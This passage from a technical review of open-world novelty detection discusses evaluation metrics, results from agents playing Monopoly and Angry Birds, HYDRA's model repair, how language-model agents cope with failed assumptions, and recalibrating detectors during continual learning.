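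These measures can be misleading. NRP depends on general skill as well as recovery, so an agent that drops from winning 80% of games to 66% still scores 1.1 against a baseline of 60%. Detection delay can be short even for an agent that detects very few changes. Pig Shooter, a simple Angry Birds agent that only shoots at pigs, had the shortest delay of the agents that Gamage and colleagues tested, at about 5 levels, but it correctly detected only about 15% of changes.

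CDT can also reward guessing. A detector could ignore the game and raise an alarm after each instance with a probability of 2%. In a trial with 20 normal instances followed by 80 novel ones, it would raise no alarm during the normal instances with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.67, and at least one during the novel instances with probability 1 − 0.98⁸⁰ = 0.80. CDT would therefore count the novelty as correctly detected in just over half of such trials.

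Musliner and colleagues saw this effect in their agent. When they removed a partly random detector from the Angry Birds version, both the false-positive rate and CDT fell. They concluded that false positives had helped CDT because novelty was so common in the tests. In a system that runs for months without a change, the same detector would produce almost only false triggers.

### The Monopoly results

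*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports results for an agent that did better than its competitors on most measures in a SAIL-ON evaluation. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three copies of a simple baseline player, with one novelty introduced along the way. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games.

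The agent looks one move ahead and chooses the move that leads to the most valuable position without too great a risk of bankruptcy. The value of a position is the sum of four terms: the agent's property, the rent it expects to gain or lose soon, the rent it expects in the long run, and the value of completing a colour set. For the last term, the agent estimates the rent R that a complete, built-up set would bring and scales it down by the number of properties it still lacks:

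scaled value = R / 2^(properties missing).

If R is 800 and the agent owns one property out of three, the scaled value is 200. If a novelty reduces the set to two properties and R stays the same, the value becomes 400. The agent reads set sizes and rents from the current state of the game, and it estimates the odds of each dice roll from the rolls it has seen. It can therefore respond to many changes by putting new numbers into the same formula. [The next section describes agents that revise the model itself.]

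The table gives the share of trials in which the agent correctly detected the novelty and the share of games it won. Class novelties included new kinds of property or action. Attribute novelties changed values such as rents and mortgage rates. Representation novelties changed where properties stood on the board or which colour set they belonged to.

| Novelty | Detected, % | Best competitor, % | Games won, % | Best competitor, % |
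|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
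| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent detected only 32% of representation novelties of medium difficulty but won 78% of games with them, slightly more than it won without any novelty. It detected 48% of hard class novelties and won 29% of games with them. The best competitor's figures were 24% and 43%, though these may come from different teams.

The formula probably explains both results. It includes set sizes, rents and dice odds, so the agent can account for a rearranged board without reporting a novelty. But it has no term for an entirely new kind of property or action, so detecting one does not give the agent a way to value it. This is a guess, because the testers did not tell Gopalakrishnan and colleagues what the novelties were.

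### Does recovery depend on detection?

Holder and colleagues drew five lessons from the programme. The most important for a system that uses novelty as a trigger is that recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Agents could do well by adapting to the change, being resilient to it, or both. An agent therefore has to divide its effort between looking for novelty and dealing with it. Characterizing a novelty (working out what kind of change had happened) also did little to help agents adapt.

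The Monopoly figures give only weak support to the first of these claims. Across the nine kinds of novelty, the correlation between the agent's detection rate and its win rate is only about 0.17, but that is calculated from just nine averages. Each average probably comes from a few dozen trials at most, since the percentages include values such as 3.3 (one in 30).

The agent may also have had little to recover from. Pinto and colleagues distinguish novelties that allow higher performance, lower it, or leave it about the same. The agent won 94% of games under medium attribute novelties, so those changes probably favoured it. Medium representation novelties did it no visible harm either, although the best competitor's win rate under them was nearly 13 points below its own normal level. A high win rate despite poor detection may therefore mean that the agent was resilient, or only that the change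 hardly affected an agent of its kind.

A missed detection also doesn't mean that the agent failed to respond. It may have updated its rents without reporting a novelty, or it may have spoiled a trial with an early false alarm and still adapted well later. The detection rates are hard to interpret without false-positive rates, which the table omits. The random detector in the earlier example would have beaten six of the nine.

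The Monopoly results show that good detection does not guarantee a win, as with the hard class novelties, and that an agent can win with poor detection. They don't show how much detection contributed in the trials where it worked. A direct test would run the same agent on the same novelties with its detector on and off, but the results include no such comparison.

Musliner and colleagues give more concrete examples of novelties that an agent can handle without detecting them. In Angry Birds, some random variation in their agent's behaviour would have been enough to get it past certain obstacles. They also found that very general tactics, such as removing whatever new object was in the way, worked without any explanation of the novelty.

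Sometimes the best response to a novelty is to change nothing. In the Minecraft domain, an axe reduces the effort of turning trees into logs, but crafting one takes more effort than it can save in a single game. An agent should therefore use an axe if it finds one, but ignore the
recipe if that is all it learns. Both are real novelties, so detecting novelty alone does not help the agent choose between these responses.

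The programme's difficulty labels were also a poor guide to how hard a novelty was to accommodate. The Monopoly agent won more games under hard representation novelties than under easy ones. DARPA had wanted a theory of novelty with numerical measures of difficulty, but Holder and colleagues report that there is still no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because it depends so heavily on the agent.

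They also conclude that acting in a world differs fundamentally from classifying images. A game-playing agent gets feedback from every move and can experiment, whereas an image classifier has to request feedback, such as labels for some of the novel images. A later section on human feedback covers this method.

### People and agents in Angry Birds

Gamage and colleagues combined their eight novelties with five physical tasks, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. They designed the levels so that solving them required interacting with the novelty, and so that the solution to the normal level no longer worked. In principle, an agent could detect the novelty just by noticing that its usual solution had failed.

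Forty-seven people, none of them experienced players, correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, nearly always on the first novel level. Datalab, the best agent on this measure, detected it in about 45% of trials and took about eight levels on average to do so. Like the other agents tested for detection, it monitored its pass rate for changes.

The table compares the pass rates of people and agents by novelty type in the later part of each trial, after they had some time to adapt. DQN Adapt is a reinforcement-learning agent with an added component for adapting to novelty, and the testers told it when each novelty began.

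| Novelty | Detected by people, % | Detected by Datalab, % | Levels passed by people, % | Levels passed by DQN Adapt, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100 | 65 | 95 | 79 |
| Agents | 95 | 49 | 85 | 73 |
| Actions | 90 | 44 | 78 | 56 |
| Relations | 100 | 27 | 97 | 0 |
| Interactions | 95 | 42 | 69 | 75 |
| Environment | 96 | 44 | 92 | 1 |
| Goals | 92 | 43 | 78 | 45 |
| Events | 97 | 46 | 76 | 21 |

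The comparison of detection rates is somewhat biased in favour of people. They played one to four normal levels per trial, while the agents played up to 40 and so had more chances to raise a false trigger. After a few trials, people could also have guessed that a change was coming. The agents had an advantage in the comparison of pass rates, because they had 40 novel levels to adapt to, while people had four. DQN Adapt did better than people only on interactions, and Gamage and colleagues note that even there it had not reached the human level after the same number of attempts.

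An agent that shot at random scored 55% for detecting interaction novelties, more than any other agent tested for detection, including Datalab. It took about 18 levels on average to detect them, because chance variation in its pass rate set off alarms at random points. These actual results show the same weakness in CDT.

DQN Adapt gives a cleaner test of the link between detection and recovery than the Monopoly agent does, because its detection was perfect. It still passed no levels when the slingshot moved to the other side, and almost none when gravity was inverted. It calculated the birds' flight paths with a supplied tool that assumed the normal slingshot position and normal gravity. The agent could not change this tool, so detecting the changes did not help in these two cases.

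Agents with the same information performed very differently depending on how they learned. When the fan appeared, a DQN agent that did no further learning passed 6% of levels, one that continued its ordinary training passed 21%, and DQN Adapt passed 73%.

For people, detection and adaptation were more closely related, though not always. When the air turbulence became slightly stronger in one of the simplest tasks, people adapted equally well whether or not they reported a change. They only had to adjust their aim a little. In a few other combinations of task and novelty, including magnetic objects in the sliding task, people who took longer to notice the novelty also tended to adapt less well. This is a correlation, and better players may have both noticed and adapted faster.

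### Hidden novelties and independent checking

The firewall makes the programme's results more credible in one respect, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify them. They still consider this secrecy essential for building open-world agents. Readers of the Monopoly paper can't tell which changes produced the 78% win rate, whether they affected the agent's strategy, or why one was "medium" and another "hard".

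Secrecy causes problems for the agent teams too. Musliner and colleagues list "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" among their lessons. When the game behaves oddly, an agent's designers may not know whether the cause is a simulator fault or the novelty being tested.

One solution would be to publish the hidden novelties after each evaluation and replace them with new ones for the next. Other researchers could then rerun the old tests, and agents would still face changes their designers had not seen. NovPhy is easier to check because its novelties, level templates and level generator are public. But designers can now prepare an agent for its eight novelties, so a high score no longer shows that the agent can handle a change nobody anticipated.

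## Agents that repair their own model of the world: HYDRA and its contemporaries

HYDRA is a design for planning agents that revise their model of the world when its predictions fail. DQN Adapt, the Angry Birds agent that could not correct its flight-path tool, had no way to do this. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) presents HYDRA agents built for three domains: a version of CartPole in which the cart can move in four directions, the Angry Birds clone Science Birds, and PogoStick, a task in the Minecraft-based PolyCraft where the agent gathers materials to craft a pogo stick.

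### Measuring a failed prediction

A HYDRA agent models its world in PDDL+, a language for planning problems. The model lists the agent's actions, sudden events such as a bird hitting a block, and continuous processes such as the bird's flight. It represents quantities like gravity as named numbers. A planner uses the model to find actions that should reach the goal, and a simulator then runs the plan through the model to predict the state of the world at each time step.

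After an episode, such as one game or one attempt to balance the pole, HYDRA compares these predictions with what happened. The inconsistency score is

C = (1/n) Σ_i γ^i ‖observed state i − predicted state i‖,

where n is the number of states and the bars stand for distance. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later states less weight, because small sensing and rounding errors build up over an episode. Perfect predictions score 0. The designers set a threshold by hand for each domain, and scores below it count as noise.

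In CartPole, where the model is accurate, the threshold is only 0.009. The Science Birds model is much less accurate, so Mohan and colleagues use a different score for it. The score is 50 for each pig whose survival the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height, and the threshold is 10. The PogoStick score mainly counts unexpected differences in the number of objects, with a threshold of 2.

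Some agents have additional monitors. The Science Birds agent has a classifier that detects unknown objects and a neural network that predicts the points each shot should earn. Mohan and colleagues report perfect detection on six kinds of level with new objects, but also mention that the classifier misclassified an orange bird as a familiar red one. The network's prediction errors separated novel from normal shots with an AUROC of 91% when gravity stopped affecting the birds, but only 53% when a storm blew them about.

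### Searching for a repair

The designers choose which of the model's numbers HYDRA may change, and by how much at a time. In CartPole, it can raise or lower the pole's length in steps of 0.1, and gravity or the cart's mass in steps of 1. HYDRA starts its search from the unchanged model and tries each possible step. For every altered model, it simulates the old plan again and compares the result with the same observations.

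The search continues from the candidate with the lowest weighted sum of inconsistency and number of steps. Counting the steps favours small repairs. The search ends once a candidate scores below the threshold.

Changing several numbers together produces a great many combinations, so a faster version, focused repair, changes only one. Mohan and colleagues justify this with an argument from fault diagnosis that if faults are independent, one fault is far more likely than two at once.

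### A worked example with a longer pole

Suppose the pole's length triples from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the cart stands still and the pole tips in one direction. For small tilts, its angle after t seconds is

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t √(3g / 2L)),

where θ₀ is the starting angle, g is gravity and L is the pole's length. A longer pole falls more slowly. With a starting angle of 0.03 radians, just under 2 degrees, the model's predictions soon differ from the observations.

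| Time, seconds | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted angle (0.5 m pole) | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.079 | 0.133 |
| Observed angle (1.5 m pole) | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.044 | 0.057 |

If γ is 0.9, the score is

C = (0.9 × 0.003 + 0.81 × 0.013 + 0.729 × 0.035 + 0.656 × 0.076) / 5 = 0.018.

This is twice the threshold, so a repair begins. A length of 0.6 metres lowers the score to 0.013, 0.7 metres to 0.0095 and 0.8 metres to 0.0071. The search stops at 0.8 metres, little more than half the true length, because the remaining error is small enough to ignore.

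A longer recording would expose that error. If the next episode starts from the same angle and lasts 0.6 seconds, the model with a 0.8-metre pole scores 0.017. HYDRA then repairs the model again and stops at a pole length of 1.1 metres. The threshold therefore determines both when a repair starts and how accurate it has to be.

The repair could also change the wrong parameter. Lowering gravity from 9.81 to 6.81 would reduce the first episode's score to 0.0089, just under the threshold. The formula contains only the ratio of gravity to length, so you can't tell from a falling pole alone which one has changed. Pushing the cart would help distinguish them, because a push tips a short pole faster than a long one whatever the gravity. Real episodes include many pushes and last up to 200 time steps, so they provide more evidence than this example.

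### How quickly HYDRA recovered

In the main CartPole experiment, Mohan and colleagues ran ten trials of 30 episodes each and made the cart ten times heavier after the seventh episode. They compared HYDRA with the same planner without repair and with two DQN agents, one of which kept learning after the change. Performance fell to about 40% of the maximum for the planners and 20% for the DQN agents. HYDRA returned to about 100% in as few as six episodes, while the DQN agent that kept learning had reached only about 40% after 300 episodes. Focused repair took 1.34 seconds on average, compared with 19 seconds for the general search.

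| Domain | Change | Threshold for a repair | Episodes to recover or adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Cart ten times heavier | 0.009 | As few as 6 |
| Science Birds | Stronger gravity | 10, in more than 3 episodes in a row | About 21 |
| PogoStick | More logs from each tree | 2 | About 1 |

The Science Birds result comes from five trials, with no learning agent for comparison. The agent found a useful repair much sooner in some trials than in others. Even before the change, it sometimes failed a level, because small errors in the model or the observations can make a shot miss.

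In PogoStick, the change made the task easier because the agent needed to cut down fewer trees. HYDRA updated the expected number of logs almost at once, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of change a shortcut. A barrier makes the best solution longer, and a delta leaves its length the same. The paper warns that an agent can miss a shortcut if it doesn't explore. For instance, it may keep fetching a key for a door that no longer needs one. HYDRA detected the extra logs because its plan already included cutting trees. Its inconsistency score can't reveal an opportunity that its plan doesn't involve.

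HYDRA also does not respond to some real changes. When Mohan and colleagues raised CartPole's gravity from 9.81 to 20, performance hardly dropped and HYDRA attempted no repair. At 40, it attempted a single repair in 30% of trials. Missing these changes did little harm because the old model still produced workable plans. At 80, the pole was uncontrollable, and HYDRA kept searching without finding a repair that helped.

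These experiments show that repair can be very fast when the model already contains the quantity that changed. They are weaker evidence about changes nobody anticipated, because Mohan and colleagues selected novelties they expected HYDRA to handle. The cart's mass was on the list of repairable numbers, and nine increments of 1 reached the correct value exactly. The DQN agents had no comparable knowledge of the physics. A learning agent trained on carts of many masses would have been a stronger baseline.

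HYDRA cannot add a storm or a new kind of object to its model by adjusting existing numbers. Mohan and colleagues say in their summary that it adapts to changed attributes and to changed global conditions such as gravity, which are two of their eight types of novelty. The extra logs, which they class as a changed interaction, would make a third.

HYDRA can sometimes adapt by changing the order of its actions, without changing its model. In one Science Birds level, hitting the lower pig first brought down blocks that then shielded the other pig. HYDRA moved the first target to the end of its list and then won about half its games, while a version that kept the old order won none.

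### Exploration and program synthesis

In 2024, Goel and others published a neurosymbolic architecture that also reacts to failed predictions, but can learn new behaviour by trial and error. According to Holder and colleagues, it combines symbolic planning with reinforcement learning, computer vision and counterfactual reasoning, and it starts detecting and adapting to novelty when an outcome violates the planner's expectations. Its designers tested it in PolyCraft.

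The two approaches suit different gaps in a model. If a tree yields five times as many logs, changing one number is enough. If a familiar action stops working and nothing in the model can replace it, the agent needs to explore. Exploration is slower, and Holder and colleagues note that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of attempts. Exploring only where the plan has failed should reduce that number, because the agent can keep the rest of its plan.

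Coltrane, a planning system tested in Monopoly and ViZDoom, changes its model by rewriting a probabilistic program, which includes random outcomes and their probabilities. In *Coltrane*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) aim for the system to immediately recognize changes that matter for the task and work out their nature from few observations. Holder and colleagues explain that the system looks for minimal changes to the program that account for its observations. It then searches for better ways to plan with the revised model and continues to improve as more observations arrive.

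Probabilities help in a game like Monopoly because a surprising result can occur without a change in the rules. With fair dice, a double six has a probability of 1 in 36, so one is weak evidence of novelty. Three double sixes in a row have a probability of about 1 in 47,000, which would make loaded dice a reasonable explanation. HYDRA's model has no probabilities. In PolyCraft, the agent plans for a tree to yield the largest usual number of logs and makes a new plan if it gets fewer. Bad luck therefore often leads to a new plan without a change to the model, but the threshold still has to allow for random variation.

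### The cost of a false trigger

In HYDRA, a false trigger can damage a sound model. If noise pushes the score over the threshold, HYDRA searches for any permitted change to the model that makes its predictions fit the noise. It might increase the model's value for the cart's mass, and later plans would use that wrong value. In an architecture that explores, the agent may instead waste time looking for a new solution when the old one still works.

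HYDRA can also respond to novelty without changing its model. When its classifier labels an object as unknown, the Science Birds agent shoots a bird at the object and the PogoStick agent picks it up. A false trigger therefore wastes only one bird or a short detour.

The Science Birds agent also changes its model or the order of its targets only after the inconsistency or reward monitor exceeds its threshold in more than three consecutive episodes. If a monitor exceeded its threshold in 10% of normal episodes and 80% of novel ones, independently each time, acting on a single episode would produce a false trigger about once every 10 normal episodes. Requiring four in a row would reduce this to about once every 11,000, but it would raise the average wait after a real change from 1.25 episodes to 7.2.

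The benefit would be smaller in practice because a rough model's errors are not independent. If the model predicts one kind of level badly, several such levels in a row could trigger a repair even though nothing has changed. Mohan and colleagues chose their thresholds by examining scores in normal trials, but they report no false-trigger rate for the inconsistency monitor.

HYDRA can reverse a bad repair because each permitted step up has a matching step down, but it does so only if the altered model's prediction errors exceed the threshold again. When Mohan and colleagues quadrupled the force of each push in CartPole, the first repair was sometimes wrong because it relied on a single episode. Later episodes corrected it, though performance varied widely between trials in the meantime. Because the environment had really changed, these trials don't show how HYDRA would recover if a false trigger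 had altered a correct model.

Another safeguard is to check an update before accepting it. *Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (Su, 2026) proposes this for robots that can add new features, categories or action routines. The robot gathers evidence for a possible change, acting if necessary, and accepts the change only after verifying it. Su reports that adapting the features raised recognition accuracy from 41.9% to 84.5%. HYDRA could similarly test each repair on a second episode before using it to plan. That would have caught the 0.8-metre pole in the worked example, but HYDRA would have had to run another episode with the old model.

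### Language-model agents and failed assumptions

Agents built on language models usually hold their assumptions about the world implicitly, in the model's weights and in the plan it writes, so they have no separate list of numbers to repair. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such agents revise a plan when an assumption fails, using command-line tasks that ranged from simple file processing to machine learning.

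The AGNI method starts with a successful attempt at a task and uses a language model to identify the assumptions it relied on. It then breaks one of these assumptions without changing the goal. For example, if the attempt saved a file in a certain folder, AGNI might make that folder read-only. An agent could still succeed by restoring write access. AGNI keeps a changed task only if the original solution fails and a revised one works.

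All seven language models did worse on the changed tasks. On the largest of three test sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5 fell from 97.0% to 74.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 78.6% to 29.4%. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of the original tasks than Kimi-2.6 (94.5% versus 92.7%) but fewer of the changed ones (61.9% versus 74.7%).

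Singh and colleagues then told the agents exactly what had changed, but not how to deal with it. This recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. Some of the gain may come from timing, since an agent that knows about a change from the start can plan for it instead of revising its plan halfway through. The Monopoly results included no such comparison.

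The difference between strong and weak agents arose after they noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 recognized the change in 80.6% of attempts and Grok-4.20 in 80.0%. But GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts, compared with 55.3% for Grok-4.20, and revised its strategy in 77.5%, compared with 47.1%. Weaker agents more often repeated an approach that had already failed.

This seems to conflict with the SAIL-ON finding that characterizing a novelty did little to help agents adapt. The results may differ because the characterizations in SAIL-ON were less specific. In its final phase, agents had to place a novelty in a general category such as "relations" or "events", which gives little guidance about what to do next. An agent that finds out a folder is read-only can tell directly what to do about it, just as HYDRA can when it finds the new mass of a cart.

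The comparison between models needs some caution because GPT-5.5 helped to build the test. It supplied the original successful attempts, and AGNI kept only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 could solve at least once. A judge based on GPT-5.5 also decided which stage of adaptation each attempt had reached. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models this way may introduce bias. They applied the judge's labels only to changed tasks, so the results don't show how often an agent wrongly diagnoses a change in a normal environment. Such an error would matter less than a bad repair in HYDRA if the agent started its next task afresh, but more if it stored the wrong diagnosis in lasting memory.

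Training on changed environments helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on command-line tasks raised its success on changed tasks only from 7.1% to 11.1%, while success on the original tasks rose from 36.3% to 56.9%. When half the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, the model reached 29.5% on new changed tasks and 59.8% on the originals. Requiring it to label each action during training as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised success to 37.9% and 64.3%. Adding rewards for particular patterns of these labels raised success on changed tasks by at most one more percentage point, and one of these rewards lowered it to 25.1%.

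## Keeping a detector calibrated while the model changes

HYDRA can keep one threshold through every repair because its inconsistency score always measures prediction errors on the same scale. A neural network's novelty score has no fixed scale, so a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images before an update may flag 1% or 30% afterward.

The forest camera's threshold was 0.30, and a clear photograph of a fox, for which the classifier's outputs were 7, 2, 1 and 0, had a novelty score of 0.01. Suppose the engineers add a fifth output for raccoon dogs, which look like foxes, and the same photograph now produces 6.2 for "raccoon dog". Even if the other four outputs stay the same, the probability of "fox" falls from 0.99 to 0.69. The novelty score rises to 0.31, so the detector flags the photograph even though the classifier still gives the right answer.

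Detectors that store information about the training data can also go out of date. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean of each class's features, and training on raccoon dogs may move the features of foxes. In the earlier example, foxes had a variance of 0.25 along one feature. If an update moves every fox by 1 unit along that feature and nobody recomputes the mean, a fox that was exactly at the mean goes from a score of 0 to 1²/0.25 = 4.

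The set of familiar animals has also grown to include raccoon dogs, and the engineers chose the old threshold without them.

### Known, unseen and forgotten images

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, measured what happens to detectors as a classifier learns in stages. After each stage, they sorted the test images into three sets. "Known" images belong to classes learned so far, and the network still classifies them correctly. "Unseen" images belong to classes it has yet to learn. "Forgotten" images come from earlier stages, and the network once classified them correctly but no longer does.

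The four detectors were softmax, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and a variational autoencoder, which is a kind of density model. One learning sequence divided the 200 classes of TinyImageNet into ten stages of 20. The other took each of its eight stages from a different image collection: flowers, scenes, birds, cars, aircraft, human actions, letters and house numbers.

The researchers compared plain fine-tuning, which trains only on the new classes, with two methods that limit forgetting. LwF trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs, and MAS penalizes changes to weights that were important in earlier stages. On TinyImageNet, softmax distinguished classes learned in earlier stages from unseen classes with an AUROC of 64% after fine-tuning, 75% with MAS and 77% with LwF. But protecting the old classes made the most recent ones harder to distinguish from unseen classes,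 lowering the AUROC from 80% with fine-tuning to 77% with LwF and 74% with MAS.

Detection generally got worse in later stages, even though the known set contained only images that the network still classified correctly. Softmax, the simplest detector, did best overall. The Mahalanobis detector relied on class means computed in earlier stages, and the autoencoder itself forgot the earlier images.

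In most of these tests, the network received a label for the stage each test image came from, which a deployed system would not have. In a more realistic version, all classes shared one output layer and the network retrained on 25 or 50 stored images per class. Detection on earlier stages still declined, though less with 50 images than with 25.

### Are forgotten images novel?

Aljundi and colleagues also tested whether a detector can distinguish forgotten images from the other two sets. The table gives the lowest error rate, in percent, that any threshold achieved at the next-to-last stage. Guessing gives 50%.

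| Sequence and learner | Forgotten or known, softmax | Forgotten or known, ODIN | Forgotten or unseen, softmax | Forgotten or unseen, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight collections, fine-tuning | 33.5 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 4.2 |
| Eight collections, LwF | 20.0 | 33.1 | 16.2 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, fine-tuning | 35.6 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 49.3 |
| TinyImageNet, LwF | 8.5 | 26.6 | 48.3 | 46.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 25 stored images per class | 30.6 | 32.3 | 46.5 | 45.5 |

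On TinyImageNet, the detectors barely distinguished forgotten images from images of classes the network had never learned. ODIN distinguished them easily on the eight collections, where the unseen images came from entirely different sources. Forest camera images are more like TinyImageNet, since new animals and those already learned appear in the same kind of photograph.

A detector there would tend to flag forgotten foxes along with raccoon dogs. The fox flags are false triggers by the definition used so far, because the system was trained on foxes, but they correctly indicate that it no longer recognizes them. The system can relearn "fox" if a person labels the flagged photographs, but a clustering algorithm may create a second class for foxes, which would make the forgetting permanent.

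### The theorem connecting detection and class-incremental learning

Better protection against forgetting improved detection of the older classes in these tests. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Open-World Continual Learning*, prove that the two abilities are linked in general. They consider a learner that receives its classes in batches, called tasks. To classify an image x, it has to determine both the task and the class within that task:

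P(class j of task k | x) = P(class j | task k, x) × P(task k | x).

The first factor is within-task prediction and the second is task prediction. The loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the losses add up:

H_class = H_within + H_task.

If both losses on the right are small, the loss on the left is small too.

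The next step connects task prediction to novelty detection. Suppose each task has a detector that outputs P′_k, the probability that the image belongs to task k, and treats images from every other task as novel. Dividing each output by the sum of them all gives a probability for each task. Let δ_i be the largest loss that detector i can have on the image. If the image belongs to task k, that task's detector outputs at least exp(−δ_k), and every other detector outputs at most 1 − exp(−δ_i). It follows that

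H_task ≤ exp(δ_k) × Σ_i (1 − exp(−δ_i)).

The right-hand side approaches zero as the detectors' losses do, so good detectors and good within-task prediction are sufficient for good class-incremental learning.

They are also necessary. If H_class is at most η, then H_within and H_task are each at most η, because neither can be negative. The correct task then has probability at least exp(−η), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−η) for any other task. The task probabilities can therefore serve as detectors, each with a loss of at most η.

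For example, let task 1 be the camera's four original species and task 2 be raccoon dogs and golden jackals. For a photograph of a raccoon dog, task 2's detector outputs 0.9, and the probability of "raccoon dog" within task 2 is 0.95. If task 1's detector outputs 0.1, the final probability is 0.9/1.0 × 0.95 = 0.86. If task 1's detector instead outputs 0.8 because the animal looks like a fox, the final probability drops to 0.9/1.7 × 0.95 = 0.50, even though task 2's outputs are the same.

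### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires that no image belong to two classes or two tasks. It describes a finished model and its losses but gives no method for training a model without forgetting. The new classes come with labels, so the proof does not cover systems that learn from images they flag themselves. Kim and colleagues warn that in such systems any detection error will carry over into learning.

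In the basic theorem, "novel" means only "from another task the system has learned", so a camera that sorts its six species perfectly could still classify an unfamiliar lynx as a fox. Kim and colleagues extend the result to unknown animals by adding a "none of these" task, whose probability is high when all the detectors reject the image. Good detection of unknown inputs is then necessary, simply because recognizing them is now part of the task.

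The experiments mostly agree with the theorem. Kim and colleagues applied ODIN to 13 trained learners on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes that they split into ten tasks. In 12 of the 13, detection and classification accuracy either both rose or both fell. With DER++, for instance, AUROC rose from 86.0% to 88.2% and accuracy from 53.7% to 55.3%. The exception was LwF, whose accuracy rose by 6.6 points while its AUROC fell slightly. The researchers attribute this to LwF's strong bias towards recent tasks, which ODIN happened to reduce.

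Replacing ODIN with a stronger method, CSI, had a much larger effect. In a learner called HAT, AUROC rose from 77.8% to 84.5% and accuracy from 41.2% to 63.3%. But CSI retrains the network with rotated images and averages several predictions, so some of the gain probably comes from better classification within tasks.

### Thresholds that follow the model

One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo (2016), in *Online Open World Recognition*, set it to the average confidence that the classifier has recently had in correct answers. After predicting a class for an image, their system receives the true label and computes its confidence C in that class, a number between 0 and 1 that falls with distance from the class mean. If n labelled images have arrived since the last new class, the threshold is

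τ = (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_n) / n.

The system marks an image as unknown if its confidence in the nearest class is τ or less. The threshold τ is a running average of the confidences for labelled images. When a new class arrives, τ returns to 0 and the average starts again. If the next three labelled images have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, τ becomes 0.8, then 0.7, and stays at 0.7.

The average confidence is a strict cut-off. If confidences are spread evenly around it, about half of all familiar images fall below it, compared with 5% under the usual rule. The method also needs a true label for every image, which would make a detector unnecessary in many applications.

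In De Rosa and colleagues' tests, one of the adapted classifiers had almost the same average confidence for familiar and novel images, so hardly any threshold could have separated them. Another classifier, which represented each class by many small regions instead of a single mean, kept the two groups well apart. Adjusting the threshold can correct the rate of false triggers, but if an update has given novel and familiar images similar scores, only a better model or scoring method will help.

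### Recalibrating with stored examples

An engineer who keeps some labelled photographs of every class can score them again after each update and choose a new cut-off that 95% of them stay below. With 100 photographs, the false-trigger rate will typically miss the intended 5% by about 2 percentage points, and with 2,000, by about half a point. These photographs should not be the ones the network retrains on to prevent forgetting. A network tends to be more confident about images it has trained on, so reusing those images would make the cut-off too low and cause extra false triggers.

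After a model update, some detectors need more than a new cut-off. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) tested more than 450 combinations of learning method and detector, and classified the detectors by the stage at which they act. Softmax and energy detectors use the current network's outputs at prediction time. The Mahalanobis distance detector needs a separate calibration step on training data, which has to be repeated after an update.

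*MAND* (Im, Lim and Kim, 2026) rebuilds a detector's reference data after every update. The system recognizes a person's activities from a body-worn camera and motion sensors. After learning new activities, it runs stored examples through the updated network and keeps the outputs, so that they come from the same version of the network as the outputs for new inputs. It then measures how far a new input's outputs are from the nearest stored ones.

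The researchers varied how many activities the system learned at a time.

| Activities added per update | AUROC, % | Best competitor, % | FPR at 95%, % | Best competitor, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89.4 | 86.4 | 44.9 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 85.1 | 47.6 | 60.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 63.9 |

If familiar inputs are the positive class, the system accepted about half of all novel activities as familiar at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Adding activities in smaller, more frequent updates made this worse. Im and colleagues also changed how the network trains and how it combines data from its sensors, so the system's advantage over competitors has several sources.

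Stored examples can also help train the detector. A second method from Kim and colleagues trains each task's model using stored images from other tasks as examples of novelty. They report that it classified more accurately than their first method, but it also started from a pretrained network. As with outlier exposure, such training may help less when later novel inputs look different from the stored images.

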